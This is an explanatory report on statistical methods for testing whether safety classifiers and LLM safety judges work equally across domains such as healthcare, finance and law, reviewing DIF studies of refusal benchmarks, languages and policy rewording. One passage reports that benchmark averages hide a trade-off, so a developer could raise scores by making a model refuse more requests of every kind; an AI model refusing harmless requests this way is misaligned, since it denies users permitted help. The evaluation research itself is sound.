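Kieslich, Lünich and Marcinkowski (2020), in *The Threats of Artificial Intelligence Scale (TAI)*, ran this kind of analysis with application domains as the groups. They randomly assigned 891 members of a German online panel to answer questions about AI in loan decisions, job recruitment or medical treatment. Each person rated twelve statements from 1 (non-threatening) to 5 (very threatening). The statements covered four functions of AI, which were recognition, prediction, recommendation and decision-making. They differed between domains only in what the AI was applied to, so one group rated AI that recommends a medical treatment and another rated AI that recommends granting credit.

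The starting model failed the chi-square test (p < .001), but its RMSEA was 0.038, which is good. Kieslich and colleagues looked for the cause instead of discarding the model. They found that two recognition statements also reflected views about prediction in the loan group, and they left the model as it was. The later steps went as follows:

| Constraint | Rise in chi-square | Degrees of freedom | p | Decision |
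|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal loadings | 26.2 | 16 | .052 | Retained |
| Equal intercepts | 32.6 | 16 | .008 | Rejected |
| Equal intercepts except for one statement | 21.3 | 14 | .094 | Retained |
| Equal noise | 123.1 | 24 | < .001 | Rejected |

The exception was a statement about AI that presets an action. Kieslich and colleagues let its intercept differ between domains, which gave them partial scalar invariance, and then compared the average threat in the three domains. For example, AI that detects diseases received an average rating of 1.84, while AI that detects the risk of a loan default received 3.04. But because the noise differed between domains, their results would not support comparing the share of people above a fixed cutoff, and companies use safety classifiers with a fixed cutoff.

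The evidence for equal loadings is weak, because the p-value of .052 is barely above the usual .05 cutoff and a larger sample might have led to a rejection. The researchers also picked the exception after seeing the results, so they might have picked a different statement with another sample. They treated the five answer options as points on a continuous scale, so they tested intercepts instead of thresholds.

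### Comparing flags at equal severity

If experts have rated the severity of each text, the Mantel-Haenszel method is a simpler test. It groups texts of similar severity and, within each group, compares the odds of a flag (the number of flagged texts divided by the number of unflagged ones) between two domains.

Suppose experts sort medical and financial texts into three severity bands, with 100 texts from each domain in each band. In the table, A and B are the numbers of flagged and unflagged medical texts in a band, C and D are the same counts for financial texts, and N is the total, 200.

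| Severity | Medical texts flagged | Financial texts flagged | Odds ratio | A × D / N | B × C / N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 10 | 5 | 2.11 | 4.75 | 2.25 |
| Moderate | 50 | 30 | 2.33 | 17.50 | 7.50 |
| Severe | 90 | 75 | 3.00 | 11.25 | 3.75 |
| Total | 150 | 110 | | 33.50 | 13.50 |

The common odds ratio is the sum of A × D / N divided by the sum of B × C / N, or 33.50 / 13.50 = 2.48. At equal severity, a medical text has about two and a half times the odds of being flagged. The Mantel-Haenszel chi-square is 16.7, far above the 5% cutoff of 3.84, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

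The Educational Testing Service (ETS), an American testing organisation, converts the ratio to its delta scale:

delta = −2.35 × ln(2.48) = −2.14

Zero means no difference, and a negative value here means that the classifier flags financial texts less readily. Cichrová, Hladká and Martinková (2026), in *Refining Effect-Size Measures and Classification for Differential Item Functioning*, explain the usual categories, which ignore the sign:

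| ETS category | Size of delta | Odds ratio | If one group's rate is 50%, the other's is |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, negligible | below 1 | below 1.53 | above 39% |
| B, moderate | 1 to 1.5 | 1.53 to 1.89 | 35% to 39% |
| C, large | 1.5 or more | 1.89 or more | 35% or lower |

The example falls well inside category C. Briggs explains that a question in this category should stay in an exam only if subject experts can justify it.

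The categories are too lenient for a safety classifier. One question that is slightly harder for some pupils has little effect on their score in a 40-question exam, because the other 39 count too. But a classifier's single flag decides whether someone sees a helpline. If it flagged 50% of moderately distressed patients and 40% of equally distressed bank customers, the difference would count as negligible under the ETS rule, but the company might reasonably want to fix it.

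The method compares texts within bands, so a different mix of severity in each domain does not by itself move the odds ratio away from 1. If the classifier flagged 10%, 50% and 90% of texts in the three bands in both domains, the odds ratio would be 1 even if most medical texts were severe and most financial texts were mild.

### When the difference depends on severity

In the worked example, the classifier flags medical texts more often in every band. Psychometricians call this uniform DIF. Under non-uniform DIF, the size of the difference changes with severity, and its direction may reverse. Suppose the classifier flags 20, 50 and 80 of every 100 medical texts in the three bands, and 10, 50 and 90 of every 100 financial texts. It flags twice as many mild texts in medicine as in finance, and misses twice as many severe ones. These differences cancel, so the common odds ratio is 1.

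Logistic regression can detect this. It models the log odds of a flag as

log odds = β0 + β1 × severity + β2 × domain + β3 × severity × domain

where domain is 0 for medicine and 1 for finance. The analyst fits the model with severity alone, then adds the domain, then adds the product of the two. If adding the domain improves the fit and adding the product does not, the DIF is uniform. If adding the product improves the fit, it is non-uniform. In the worked example the odds ratio rises from 2.11 to 3.00 across the bands, but with 100 texts in each cell chance could easily produce a rise of that size. The regression can also use finely graded severity ratings without sorting them into bands.

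Methods based on item response theory (IRT) are useful when severity has to come from the indicators themselves. IRT gives each indicator a curve,

P(flag) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is severity, b is the severity at which the chance of a flag reaches 50%, and a sets how steeply the curve rises. A different b in finance produces uniform DIF, and a different a produces non-uniform DIF. *Analyzing Process Data from Computer-Based Assessments* (2026) describes the standard test. The analyst fits one model with the same a and b in both groups and another that lets them differ, then checks whether the second explains the data better than chance would allow. Cichrová and colleagues connect the curves to the ETS categories. For an indicator with a equal to 1, a shift of 0.43 in b marks the start of moderate DIF and a shift of 0.64 the start of large DIF.

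For a classifier with one score and a set of expert ratings, logistic regression is usually the best choice, because it handles both kinds of DIF and does not need several indicators. But a test of flags at 0.7 covers only that cutoff, and the classifier could still treat the domains differently around 0.4. Analysts should repeat the test at other cutoffs or, if the scores are spread out enough, regress the score on severity and domain. They should also check whether scores vary more around the regression line in one domain than in another.

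### Finding indicators that can serve as anchors

Methods that rely on the classifier's own indicators need some indicators, called anchors, that work the same way in every domain and so fix the common scale. *Detecting Differential Item Functioning across Multiple Groups Using Group Pairwise Penalty* (Lyu, Wang and Xu, 2025) shows how much the conclusion depends on these anchors. Suppose a distress rubric has ten items, and bank texts score lower than hospital texts on six and the same on four. Distress may be equal in both domains, with the six items understating it in the bank texts. Or it may be lower among bank customers, with the other four items overstating it. Both explanations can fit the data equally well.

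Automatic methods select between the two explanations by assuming that most items have no DIF. They would select the one with four faulty items over the one with six, which implies that bank customers are less distressed. The assumption is sensible for an exam whose questions specialists have already vetted, but weaker for category scores from one classifier, because a word such as "terminal" could raise most of the scores together.

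Researchers can strengthen the analysis by choosing anchors by their content. An item about explicit statements that the writer wants to die is a plausible anchor, because people in any setting may say this in similar words. An item about bodily symptoms is a poor anchor, because patients describe symptoms for many reasons.

Analysts can also purify the matching measure by removing the influence of indicators that show DIF. Briggs demonstrates this with a 31-question maths test taken by about 1,500 pupils. The program estimates ability from all the questions and flags those that work differently for girls and boys. It then gives the flagged questions separate parameters for each sex, estimates ability again, and repeats the process until two rounds in a row flag the same questions. After four rounds it had flagged five questions, and accounting for them had cut the boys' average advantage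 by more than a third, from 0.14 to 0.09 standard deviations. If most of the questions had been biased in the same direction, the program could have flagged the unbiased ones instead.

With three domains, analysts also have to decide which pairs to compare. Many methods compare every group with a single reference group. Suppose healthcare is the reference, and an indicator's difficulty is 0.1 lower in law and 0.1 higher in finance. Each difference may be too small to detect, even though law and finance differ by 0.2. Lyu and colleagues' method compares every pair, and in their simulations it identified DIF more accurately than existing methods, even with several small groups.

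### Matching on the classifier's own score

Matching texts on the classifier's overall score, as examiners match pupils on their total marks, cannot reveal a difference between domains if the classifier has only one output. If the threshold is 0.7, the classifier flags every text that scores 0.74, whatever its domain. An analyst could instead compare how often texts with the same score have the problem in each domain, but that would test calibration.

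Matching on the total of several category scores is only partly better. *Item Response Theory* (2021), a review of the field, notes that when the Mantel-Haenszel method tests one item for DIF, it assumes that all the other items are free of it. If clinical vocabulary raises every category score, it raises the total as well, so matching on the total hides the bias.

The SIBTEST method reduces the circularity by leaving the item under test out of the matching score. It can also match on a subset of items that researchers believe to be free of DIF. Researchers still need some way to identify those items, so expert ratings remain the better basis for matching.

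### Errors in the expert ratings

Expert ratings contain errors too, and these can make DIF appear where none exists. Suppose one expert's ratings are as noisy as the scores in the earlier example, where hospital messages had an average severity of 5 and bank messages an average of 2. If a message from each domain is rated 4, applying the same weights of 0.8 to the rating and 0.2 to the domain average gives an estimated true severity of 4.2 for the hospital message and 3.6 for the bank message. An invariant classifier will therefore tend to score the hospital message higher. Averaging the ratings of two experts with independent errors would reduce the gap in estimated severity from 0.6 to 0.33, and averaging four would reduce it to 0.18. SIBTEST includes a statistical correction for this.

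Sunkavalli found the same effect when comparing language models with human markers. On Brazilian practice essays marked out of 1,000, the models scored the essays that humans ranked in the bottom fifth 62 points higher than the humans did on average, and those in the top fifth 216 points lower. Errors in the human scores alone would produce this pattern, because some essays rank at the bottom or top only because the human marked them too low or too high. To check for this, Sunkavalli used four sets of American essays that two people had marked independently, grouped the essays by the first person's mark, and compared the models' marks with the second person's. The pattern remained in two sets, disappeared in one and reversed in the other. Evaluators of safety classifiers can use the same check if a second expert rates the texts.

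Severity bands can also be too wide. If "moderate" covers severities from 3 to 5, the hospital texts in it may average 4.3 and the bank texts 3.7. Stewart and colleagues use three bands, as the worked example does, while *Finding Words Associated with DIF* (2025) uses ten. Texts in narrower bands are closer in severity, but each band contains fewer of them.

Experts may also apply different standards in different domains. If nurses rate the hospital messages and debt advisers rate the bank messages, the nurses may reserve "severe" for cases that the advisers rarely see. A difference between the raters would then look like a difference in the classifier. If every expert rates some texts from every domain, the many-facet model that Sachdeva and Boudol use can separate each rater's strictness from each text's severity. It would still miss a tendency that all the experts share, such as reading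 legal prose as calm.

Using language models as the raters would save money but add another source of error. In each set of American essays, the two human markers' averages differed by about 1% of the score range, while the gap between the strictest and most lenient models ranged from 15% to 33%. Sunkavalli also found that 5 of 11 models changed in strictness between the Brazilian and American essays. The cause is unclear because the two collections differed in language, marking scheme and type of essay, but a correction for strictness in one setting may not work in another. Sachdeva and Boudol's 82 significant terms are another reason for caution, since a language model that treats some groups differently could introduce the bias under study into the matching measure.

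### How many texts, and how to show equality

In the worked example, which uses 600 texts, the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 1.6 to 3.8, so the true difference could be moderate or large by the ETS standard. With 20 texts in each cell and the same percentages, the interval would run from 0.95 to 6.5, and the analyst could not rule out equal treatment.

Cichrová and colleagues simulated samples of 100 to 10,000. With 500 or fewer, most tests missed a fairly small difference. With 1,000 or more, some measures classified 10% to 40% of very small differences as moderate. Even then, one common measure, based on how much of the variation a model explains, classified a substantial difference as negligible. Evaluators should therefore report the odds ratio and its interval along with any category.

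In equivalence testing, the analyst chooses in advance the largest acceptable difference between domains, and concludes that they are equivalent only if the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference falls within that limit. A standard test that finds no significant difference does not show that the domains are equal, because a small sample can easily miss a real difference.

Sunkavalli used this approach to test whether new versions of language models agreed with human markers as well as the old versions did, and set the limit at a change of 0.02 in a standard measure of agreement. For one pair of Llama models, the interval ran from −0.013 to +0.030, so the result was inconclusive. The interval included zero, so there was no significant change, but it extended beyond 0.02, so the test did not show equivalence either.

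Suppose the company accepts any odds ratio in the ETS negligible range, from 0.65 to 1.53, and the classifier flags exactly 10, 50 and 90 of every 100 texts in both domains. With 20 texts per cell, the 90% interval runs from 0.45 to 2.2, so the classifier fails the equivalence test despite identical flag rates. With 100 per cell, the interval is 0.70 to 1.43, and it passes. But flag rates in real samples rarely match exactly, so even a truly invariant classifier would pass only about a quarter of the time with 100 per cell. Raising its chance of passing to 80% would take about 220 texts per cell, or 1,320 in all. Ruling out a gap as small as 50% against 45% among moderately severe texts would take nearly 6,000 expert-rated texts.

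## Item-level tests run so far on safety benchmarks, developers and languages

Researchers have so far applied item-level tests mainly to language models, to compare developers or languages. No study seems to have used them to compare how a safety classifier works in healthcare, finance and law. A search of preprints up to December 2026 found none, but it could have missed a journal article or a company's internal work.

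Most of the evidence comes from four studies published in 2026. Stewart and colleagues tested whether the requests in a safety benchmark work the same way for models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Two of the studies compared languages. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues) covers refusals of harmful requests, and *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard) covers mathematics and general knowledge. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues) examines how many attributes eight safety benchmarks measure, but does not compare groups.

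| Study | Examinees | Items | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stewart and colleagues | 81 language models | 398 harmful requests | OpenAI and Anthropic; closed and open models |
| Fonseca Rivera and colleagues | 192 language models | 5,255 prompts | None |
| Zhang and colleagues | 61 configurations of 16 language models | 315 harmful requests | 10 languages |
| Dhar and colleagues | 102 language models for maths, 103 for knowledge | 250 maths problems, 400 knowledge questions | 11 languages for maths, 7 for knowledge |

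A configuration is a model run with particular settings for how random its replies are.

### One score, several attributes

A differential item functioning (DIF) test matches examinees on an attribute, so the matching score should measure only that attribute. Stewart and colleagues used results from HELM Safety, a Stanford University leaderboard, to check whether scores measured only the tendency to refuse harmful requests. Four of its datasets could plausibly measure refusal. On three, the models passed more than 90% of the items, which left too little variation to analyse. On the fourth, HarmBench, they passed 67%.

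The 398 HarmBench items comprise 199 direct requests for harmful help, 99 requests placed in a longer context and 100 requests to reproduce copyrighted text. Two language models had graded each reply on a five-point scale, and Stewart and colleagues counted a reply as a pass only if both gave it full marks. They fitted IRT models to 80% of the results and used them to predict the rest. They judged the predictions mainly by log-loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the IRT model gave to the actual result, so lower values are better. The last column below converts each log-loss to a typical value of p, the geometric mean.

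| IRT model | Log-loss | Typical p |
|---|---|---|
| One attribute, two parameters per item | 0.470 | 63% |
| One attribute, three parameters per item | 0.322 | 72% |
| Three attributes, one for each type of request | 0.258 | 77% |
| Seven attributes, one for each subject | 0.255 | 77% |

The third parameter gives each item a minimum chance of a pass, no matter how rarely the language model refuses overall. A model with three attributes predicted results better than the best single-attribute model in all five random splits of the data. Grouping the requests into seven subjects, such as cybercrime and harassment, improved the predictions only slightly more and required more parameters.

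Much of the difference seems to come from copyright. Stewart and colleagues point out that whether a model reproduces a protected text depends mostly on what it memorised in training, and less on whether it recognises a request as harmful. With two parameters per item, using three attributes instead of one reduced log-loss by 0.212. When they removed the copyright items and gave direct and contextual requests an attribute each, the reduction was only 0.015. Without copyright items, HarmBench would therefore come much closer to measuring a single tendency to refuse.

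Fonseca Rivera and colleagues covered a wider range of behaviour. They fitted a separate IRT model to each of their eight benchmarks, then ran a factor analysis on the ability scores of the 134 models with complete data. One factor explained 47% of the variation between models, and three explained 77%. The first factor, which they call refusal strictness, has HarmBench and two other sets of harmful requests at one end and OR-Bench-Hard at the other. OR-Bench-Hard gives credit for answering harmless requests that look harmful, and models that did well on HarmBench tended to do badly on it. A simple average over the benchmarks hides this trade-off, and a developer could raise that average by making a model refuse more requests of every kind.

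The second factor, truthfulness, was almost unrelated to refusal strictness, with a correlation of 0.01. The third factor, named "contextual harm", combines AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, with Health-ORSC, a set of health questions. This factor is less certain because it may partly reflect the scoring method. Only these two of the eight benchmarks score replies by matching strings of text. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues treat only the existence of at least two factors as firmly established.

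Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, concluded that safety is mainly one attribute. They required the main dimension to account for at least 3 times as much variation as the next, and found ratios of 7.4 in their main dataset and 3.3 in a second. The disagreement is probably smaller than it looks, because their main dataset was meant to contain only harmful requests and has no separate tests of truthfulness or excessive refusal. Models may well refuse different kinds of harmful request through one general tendency, while a broader set of benchmarks also measures other things.

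A single ability score can also reproduce a benchmark's ranking of models even if it mixes several attributes. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) fitted a one-attribute model to each of six benchmarks, including HarmBench, to make testing more efficient. The resulting ability scores ranked models almost exactly as the raw pass rates did, with rank correlations of at least 0.97. But if a benchmark's pass rate mixes refusal with memorised text, an ability score that closely matches its ranking probably mixes them too.

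### OpenAI and Anthropic models at equal refusal

On average, OpenAI's 21 models passed 87% of the HarmBench items and Anthropic's 11 passed 89%. Stewart and colleagues sorted the models into three bands of estimated refusal ability and applied the Mantel-Haenszel method.

Testing 398 items at the usual 5% level would flag about 20 by chance. The researchers therefore simulated 5,000 datasets without DIF and chose a cutoff so that only 5% of those datasets had any item above it. Thirteen items exceeded the cutoff when they matched models on a single refusal score, but only one did when they matched models separately on direct, contextual and copyright requests. A logistic regression flagged 17 items with the single score and 2 with separate matching.

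The drop from 13 to 1 suggests that most of the apparent DIF came from mixing attributes. Suppose one developer's models are unusually good at refusing copyright requests. If one of them has the same overall score as another developer's model, it must do worse on other requests. Copyright items and other items may then both show DIF, even though each item measures its own type of refusal equally well for both developers.

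But Stewart and colleagues warn that narrower matching can also hide real differences. The copyright score comes from the same items that the researchers are testing. If something irrelevant makes all of those items easier for one developer's models, their higher scores will look like greater ability, and no single item will stand out. Either explanation would account for the drop in flags.

Some differences between the developers remained. Without the correction for testing many items, the Mantel-Haenszel method flagged 94 items under the single score and 50 under the three separate scores, still well above the 20 expected by chance. When the researchers matched models within the seven subjects, two cybercrime items exceeded the strict cutoff, and the logistic regression flagged four. The results therefore do not establish that the benchmark works identically for both developers.

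The comparison of closed and open models showed a different pattern, with a large impact but little DIF. Closed models passed 78% of the items and open models 51%, yet no item exceeded the strict cutoff under any of the matching scores. A large gap in flag rates between a hospital and a bank could also reflect a large impact with little DIF.

### The same requests in ten languages

Languages are closer than developers to deployment domains, because what varies is the text. The guardrails that Zhang and colleagues studied are the models' own refusals, and GPT-5.2, a language model from OpenAI, acted as the safety classifier that graded the replies. Each configuration answered each request ten times in each language, which produced 1.9 million replies. Their model is

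P(safe) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)]))

where θ is the model's general safety and δ is how far its safety in a given language departs from that. β is the difficulty of the prompt in English, γ is the extra difficulty of every prompt in the language, and τ is the extra difficulty of this prompt in this language. A value of τ other than zero is DIF. As before, a sets the steepness of the curve, and δ, γ and τ are all zero in English.

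Suppose a is 1, a model has a general safety of 1, and a prompt has a difficulty of 0. The chance of a safe reply in English is 73%. If δ is 0 and Swahili adds 0.3 to the difficulty of every prompt and a further 0.7 to this one, the chance falls to 50%.

Zhang and colleagues could not separate γ from τ using the replies alone, because raising γ by 0.5 and lowering every prompt's τ by 0.5 would leave all the predictions unchanged. They therefore used anchors, which are prompts whose τ they kept close to zero. To choose them, they excluded prompts that almost always or almost never received a safe reply, then picked the 40 that differed least from English on a standard DIF statistic.

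Repeated purification was tried first, but it left no anchors because almost every prompt shifted in at least one language. The Mantel-Haenszel statistic could not be calculated for about a third of the combinations of prompt and language, because some bands contained too few results. It put nearly all the other combinations in the ETS category for large DIF.

Zhang and colleagues tested their method on simulated data in which they knew which prompts had differential item functioning (DIF). When half of the prompts had DIF, the share of anchors with DIF among those the method chose was only 4% if equal numbers of the affected prompts were too hard and too easy, but 60% if all of them were too hard, which is worse than choosing at random. The second case is more worrying for a distress classifier, because clinical vocabulary could raise most of its scores together.

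The choice of reference language also affected which values of τ were largest. When Zhang and colleagues replaced English with other languages, any two versions of the analysis shared on average about 55 of their 100 largest values. That is far more than chance would produce, but a researcher looking for faulty prompts would still get a rather different list from each reference language. One of their main findings, that the model was least safe in English in 22 of the 61 configurations, hardly changed. With other reference languages, the number was between 19 and 22. xAI's Grok models gave unsafe replies to 22% of requests in English and 12% in Bengali, although earlier research had suggested that models would fail more often in languages with less training data.

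Some of the largest values of τ came from bad translations, such as "hot-wire a car" becoming "warm a car", but translation quality explained only about 1% of the overall variation in τ. Native speakers examined 30 well-translated prompts with extreme values and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12, such as a reference to an American institution. So even an accurately translated prompt can work differently in another setting.

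The grader could also have caused some of the DIF by being stricter in some languages than in others. Zhang and colleagues compared GPT-5.2's grades with those of two other language models and found that the three disagreed on 18% of the replies with the most extreme values of τ and on 10% of the rest. The overall correlation between disagreement and the size of τ was only 0.10, so disagreement explains little of the DIF. The comparison would miss a bias that all three graders share.

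### Maths and knowledge questions in translation

Dhar and colleagues tested capability benchmarks, so their results are not direct evidence about safety, but they show how common DIF can be when questions have clear answers. They used the quarter of the questions whose difficulty ranking varied least between languages as anchors and tested the rest against English.

In MGSM, a set of school maths problems, an average of 48.3% of the tested questions had significant differential item functioning (DIF). In Global MMLU, which covers six subject areas, the average was 31.8%. For a model with an even chance of answering a question correctly in English, translation changed that chance by about 22 percentage points on average, and by about 38 points for the questions with significant DIF.

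The MGSM figure excludes the 63 anchor problems. If none of them had DIF, the share of all 250 problems with DIF would be about 36%. In Global MMLU, 69% of the tested questions had DIF in Swahili, compared with 21% to 27% in each of the other five languages. Without Swahili, the average would be 24%. Because one unusual group can have a large effect on an average, an evaluator comparing three domains should report each pair separately.

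The rate also varied by subject, at 25.9% for medical questions and 32.6% for business questions. Each rate comes from comparing languages, such as medical questions in English with the same questions in Japanese, so the rates do not show whether anything measures the same attribute in medicine and business.

Different measures of stability can give opposite results. Dhar and colleagues found that the order of questions from easy to hard was more consistent between languages in science subjects than in others. Yet science, technology, engineering and mathematics had the highest rate of DIF of any subject area, at 45.1%. Questions can keep roughly the same order while the gaps in difficulty between them change a lot. A measure that depends only on order, such as AUROC, would not detect those changes.

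### Small and related samples of models

Stewart and colleagues had only 11 Anthropic models, fewer than four per band on average, whereas exam boards can test thousands of pupils. Estimates from samples this small can be very unstable. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models into random halves and used one half to find the 25 HarmBench items that separated safer from less safe models most sharply. In the other half, those items separated the models only 38% as sharply on average. The figure rose to 76% when they added assumptions that pull extreme estimates towards typical values.

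Models from one developer also share training methods and data, so 21 OpenAI models provide less information than 21 unrelated ones would. Stewart and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated the DIF they found under the single score. Zhang and colleagues tested 61 configurations of 16 models, and configurations of the same model had nearly identical safety estimates. They repeated the analysis with one configuration per model and got much the same results. English was the least safe language for 6 of the 16 models (37.5%), compared with 36.1% of all the configurations.

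In *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, Zheng and Yang (2026) tested for DIF between model families, such as Llama and Qwen, using between 1,823 and 5,000 models for each of five capability benchmarks. To keep related models together, they put all models from one owner into the same half of the data. They used one half to find items with little DIF, then ranked the models in the other half on those items alone.

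The overall rankings barely changed. But in four of the five benchmarks, 31% to 47% of pairs swapped places when the models came from different families and their original scores were within one percentage point of each other. With equally short random selections of items, only 11% to 25% of these pairs did. The fifth benchmark showed no such excess. DIF therefore matters most when the gap is small. A bias too small to explain the difference between flag rates of 6% and 2% might still reverse the order of 6% and 5.5%.

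A company testing a classifier can use many thousands of texts, but some of these will be related too. For example, ten messages from one patient are not independent. The company could follow Zheng and Yang and keep all the messages from one writer, or from one hospital, on the same side of any split of the data.

### From languages to hospitals, banks and law firms

Three domains should not be too many groups for an item-level test. *Measurement Non-invariance in Complex Psychometric Systems*, a 2026 thesis from the University of Washington, analyses 6,005 groups, each a different way of formatting a prompt, for five language models.

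The closest design to the one a company would need comes from research on public opinion. *Is the Platform Part of the Measurement?* (2026) sets out a protocol for testing whether software that labels the sentiment of comments about policy works the same way on different online platforms. The protocol treats the comments as examinees and the platforms as groups. Its indicators are the presence or absence of each of eight emotions and a label of positive, negative or neutral. It first checks how many attributes these indicators measure on each platform. It then fixes the common scale in three ways and accepts a verdict only if all three agree; otherwise, the result is inconclusive. A company could adapt this design by replacing the platforms with hospitals, banks and law firms, and the emotions with a distress classifier's category scores.

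In the language studies, the same models answer translations of the same requests, so researchers can compare each model with itself across languages. The company would lose this advantage when comparing domains, because it would have to match different texts from each domain using expert ratings of severity.

The HarmBench results also suggest analyzing a classifier's categories separately. If most of a hospital's flags are for self-harm and most of a bank's are for fraud, an overall "unsafe" score mostly reflects self-harm at the hospital and fraud at the bank. Matching texts on that score could produce DIF between the domains even if each category score worked perfectly. Matching on separate expert ratings for each kind of problem would avoid this.

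These tests require results for individual texts. Stewart and colleagues could audit HarmBench because HELM publishes the grade for every reply, and *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that data at this level should be published for all AI evaluations. Patients' messages and legal files are confidential, but the tests do not need their wording. A vendor could release a table of each text's domain, category scores and expert ratings, and outside researchers could use it to run most of the analyses.

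## Experiments that hold the content fixed and change the wording, policy or judge

Item-level tests have to match different texts on severity, and the matching is never perfect. An experiment can avoid it by scoring the same texts under two conditions. In the straight-line model, the gap between the average scores of two sets of texts is

(τ₁ − τ₂) + (λ₁ξ̄₁ − λ₂ξ̄₂)

where ξ̄ is the average severity of each set. With different datasets, the gap may simply reflect different severities. If both conditions use the same texts, ξ̄₁ equals ξ̄₂, so any gap too large for chance must come from the instrument.

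*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) examines language models that rate applications differing only in the applicant's name. When the analysis compared ratings of the same applications, the estimated effects of rewording the hiring instructions on the gap between racial groups were −0.01 and −0.02 rating points, with intervals that included zero. The effect had seemed larger when the mix of applications differed between groups.

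Most of these experiments test judges, general-purpose language models that grade text according to written instructions. Researchers have changed the wording of the policy, the judge and the rating scale.

### Rewording a safety policy

Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, gave judges a written policy and a record of what an AI agent had done, and asked for a verdict of safe or unsafe. The policy had six rules, which covered fraud, illegal activity and the sharing of user data, among other things. Weng and colleagues set three requirements:

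1. Rewording the policy without changing its meaning should not change the verdict.
2. Making the policy more lenient should change verdicts from unsafe to safe, and hardly ever the other way.
3. Unstable verdicts should fall mainly on ambiguous records, meaning those that human labellers marked differently under strict and lenient standards.

A judge that ignored the policy would meet the first requirement perfectly, but it would fail the second.

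One example rule is "The agent must not share private information without verified authorization." A language model reworded such rules in three ways that should preserve the meaning. It rearranged the sentence, substituted synonyms, or put the exception first, so that the example above would begin by allowing authorised sharing. Three annotators then compared each rewrite with the original on six points: the strength of the obligation, the behaviour covered, the exceptions, the burden of proof, the default verdict in doubtful cases, and how serious a risk must be to count. A rewrite passed only if all three annotators found all six unchanged. On the first attempt 97% passed, and the model redid the others until they passed too.

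A judge sometimes gives different verdicts on the same input. Weng and colleagues therefore took the share of verdicts that changed after a rewrite and subtracted the share that differed between identical runs. The three middle columns show the result, which is negative when a rewrite changed fewer verdicts than a rerun did.

| Judge | Differed between identical runs | Sentence rearranged | Synonyms | Exception first | Changed from strict to lenient policy |
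|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.3% | −0.6% | 2.7% | 61.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.5% | 1.1% | 6.4% | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 1.2% | 0.6% | 9.1% | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 10.4% | 5.8% | 6.6% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 6.3% | 0.0% | −1.5% | −0.8% | 59.0% |

Averaged over the three kinds of rewrite, the effect was statistically significant for Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. In one case, an agent republished copyrighted public-health material, which human labellers considered safe. DeepSeek-V3.2 also labelled it safe in three identical runs, but labelled it "unsafe" after a synonym replaced "must not".

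Weng and colleagues' figures only partly support their conclusion that judges respond to meaningful and meaningless changes with comparable strength. Switching to a lenient policy changed far more verdicts than any rewrite that preserved the meaning, and all but one of those verdicts went from unsafe to safe. The conclusion fits smaller changes of meaning better. For Claude Haiku 4.5, weakening "must not" to "should avoid" changed 4.9% of verdicts beyond the rerun rate, less than putting the exception first, which preserved the meaning.

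Hard cases do not explain why verdicts changed under equivalent rewrites, because verdicts on clear records changed about as often as those on ambiguous ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 each judged 100 clear and 50 ambiguous records under five kinds of rewrite, three of them equivalent. Equivalent rewrites changed 3.3% of Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts on clear records and 4.0% on ambiguous ones. For DeepSeek-V3.2, the rates were 3.7% and 3.3%. Clear records under equivalent rewrites accounted for between 18% and 43% of all changed verdicts, but this share is less informative because it depends on the design. Changes scattered at random would put 40% in this category.

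The judges also differed in which risk domains, meaning types of risk rather than sectors such as finance, made them most sensitive to rewording. GPT-5.4-mini was most sensitive on operational and ethical risks, Claude Haiku 4.5 on privacy and operational risks, and DeepSeek-V3.2 on unauthorised access. Gemini 3 Flash was sensitive in all domains. If hospital conversations mostly raise privacy risks and bank conversations mostly raise access risks, one judge could be less stable in the hospital and another in the bank. But some domains had as few as 15 records. With three rewrites of each, a single changed verdict moves the rate by about two percentage points, so chance could account for much of the pattern.

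A second policy, built from a different list of risks, changed the judges' ranking for steadiness. GPT-5.4-mini was the steadiest of the four smaller judges under the first policy, with an average effect of 1.1%, but the least steady under the second, at 6.1%. Claude Haiku 4.5's average effect fell from 3.6% to 0.5%. A good result under a bank's policy is therefore weak evidence of how the same judge would perform under a hospital's.

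Adding version numbers and review notes to a policy changed 43 of 800 verdicts across the four smaller judges, 35 of them from safe to unsafe. Rerunning the judges would also have changed some verdicts, but probably not so heavily in one direction. Real policies differ much more than these did, and Weng and colleagues did not test documents with hundreds of clauses, legal terminology or exceptions specific to one field.

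### When each domain writes its own policy

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models take the policy as part of their input. *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) describes an internal test in which the models received several policies at once, and an answer counted as correct only if it matched the reference labels for all of them. The larger model got 46.3% right and the smaller one 43.6%, compared with 43.2% for GPT-5-thinking, a general-purpose model. Requiring every label to match lowers the scores. If there were five policies and errors were independent, a model that was right 86% of the time on each policy would score about 47%. OpenAI also found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples can still do better than a model that reasons from the policy alone.

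Flags raised under different policies mean different things, and their rates can differ widely. In Weng and colleagues' experiment, the strict policy used phrases such as "no exceptions" and instructed the judge to choose "unsafe" when in doubt, while the lenient one instructed it to lean towards "safe". DeepSeek-V3.2 gave different verdicts under the two policies on 141 of 200 records. A bank using the strict policy and a hospital using the lenient one would report very different rates from identical conversations, though each rate would be correct under its own policy.

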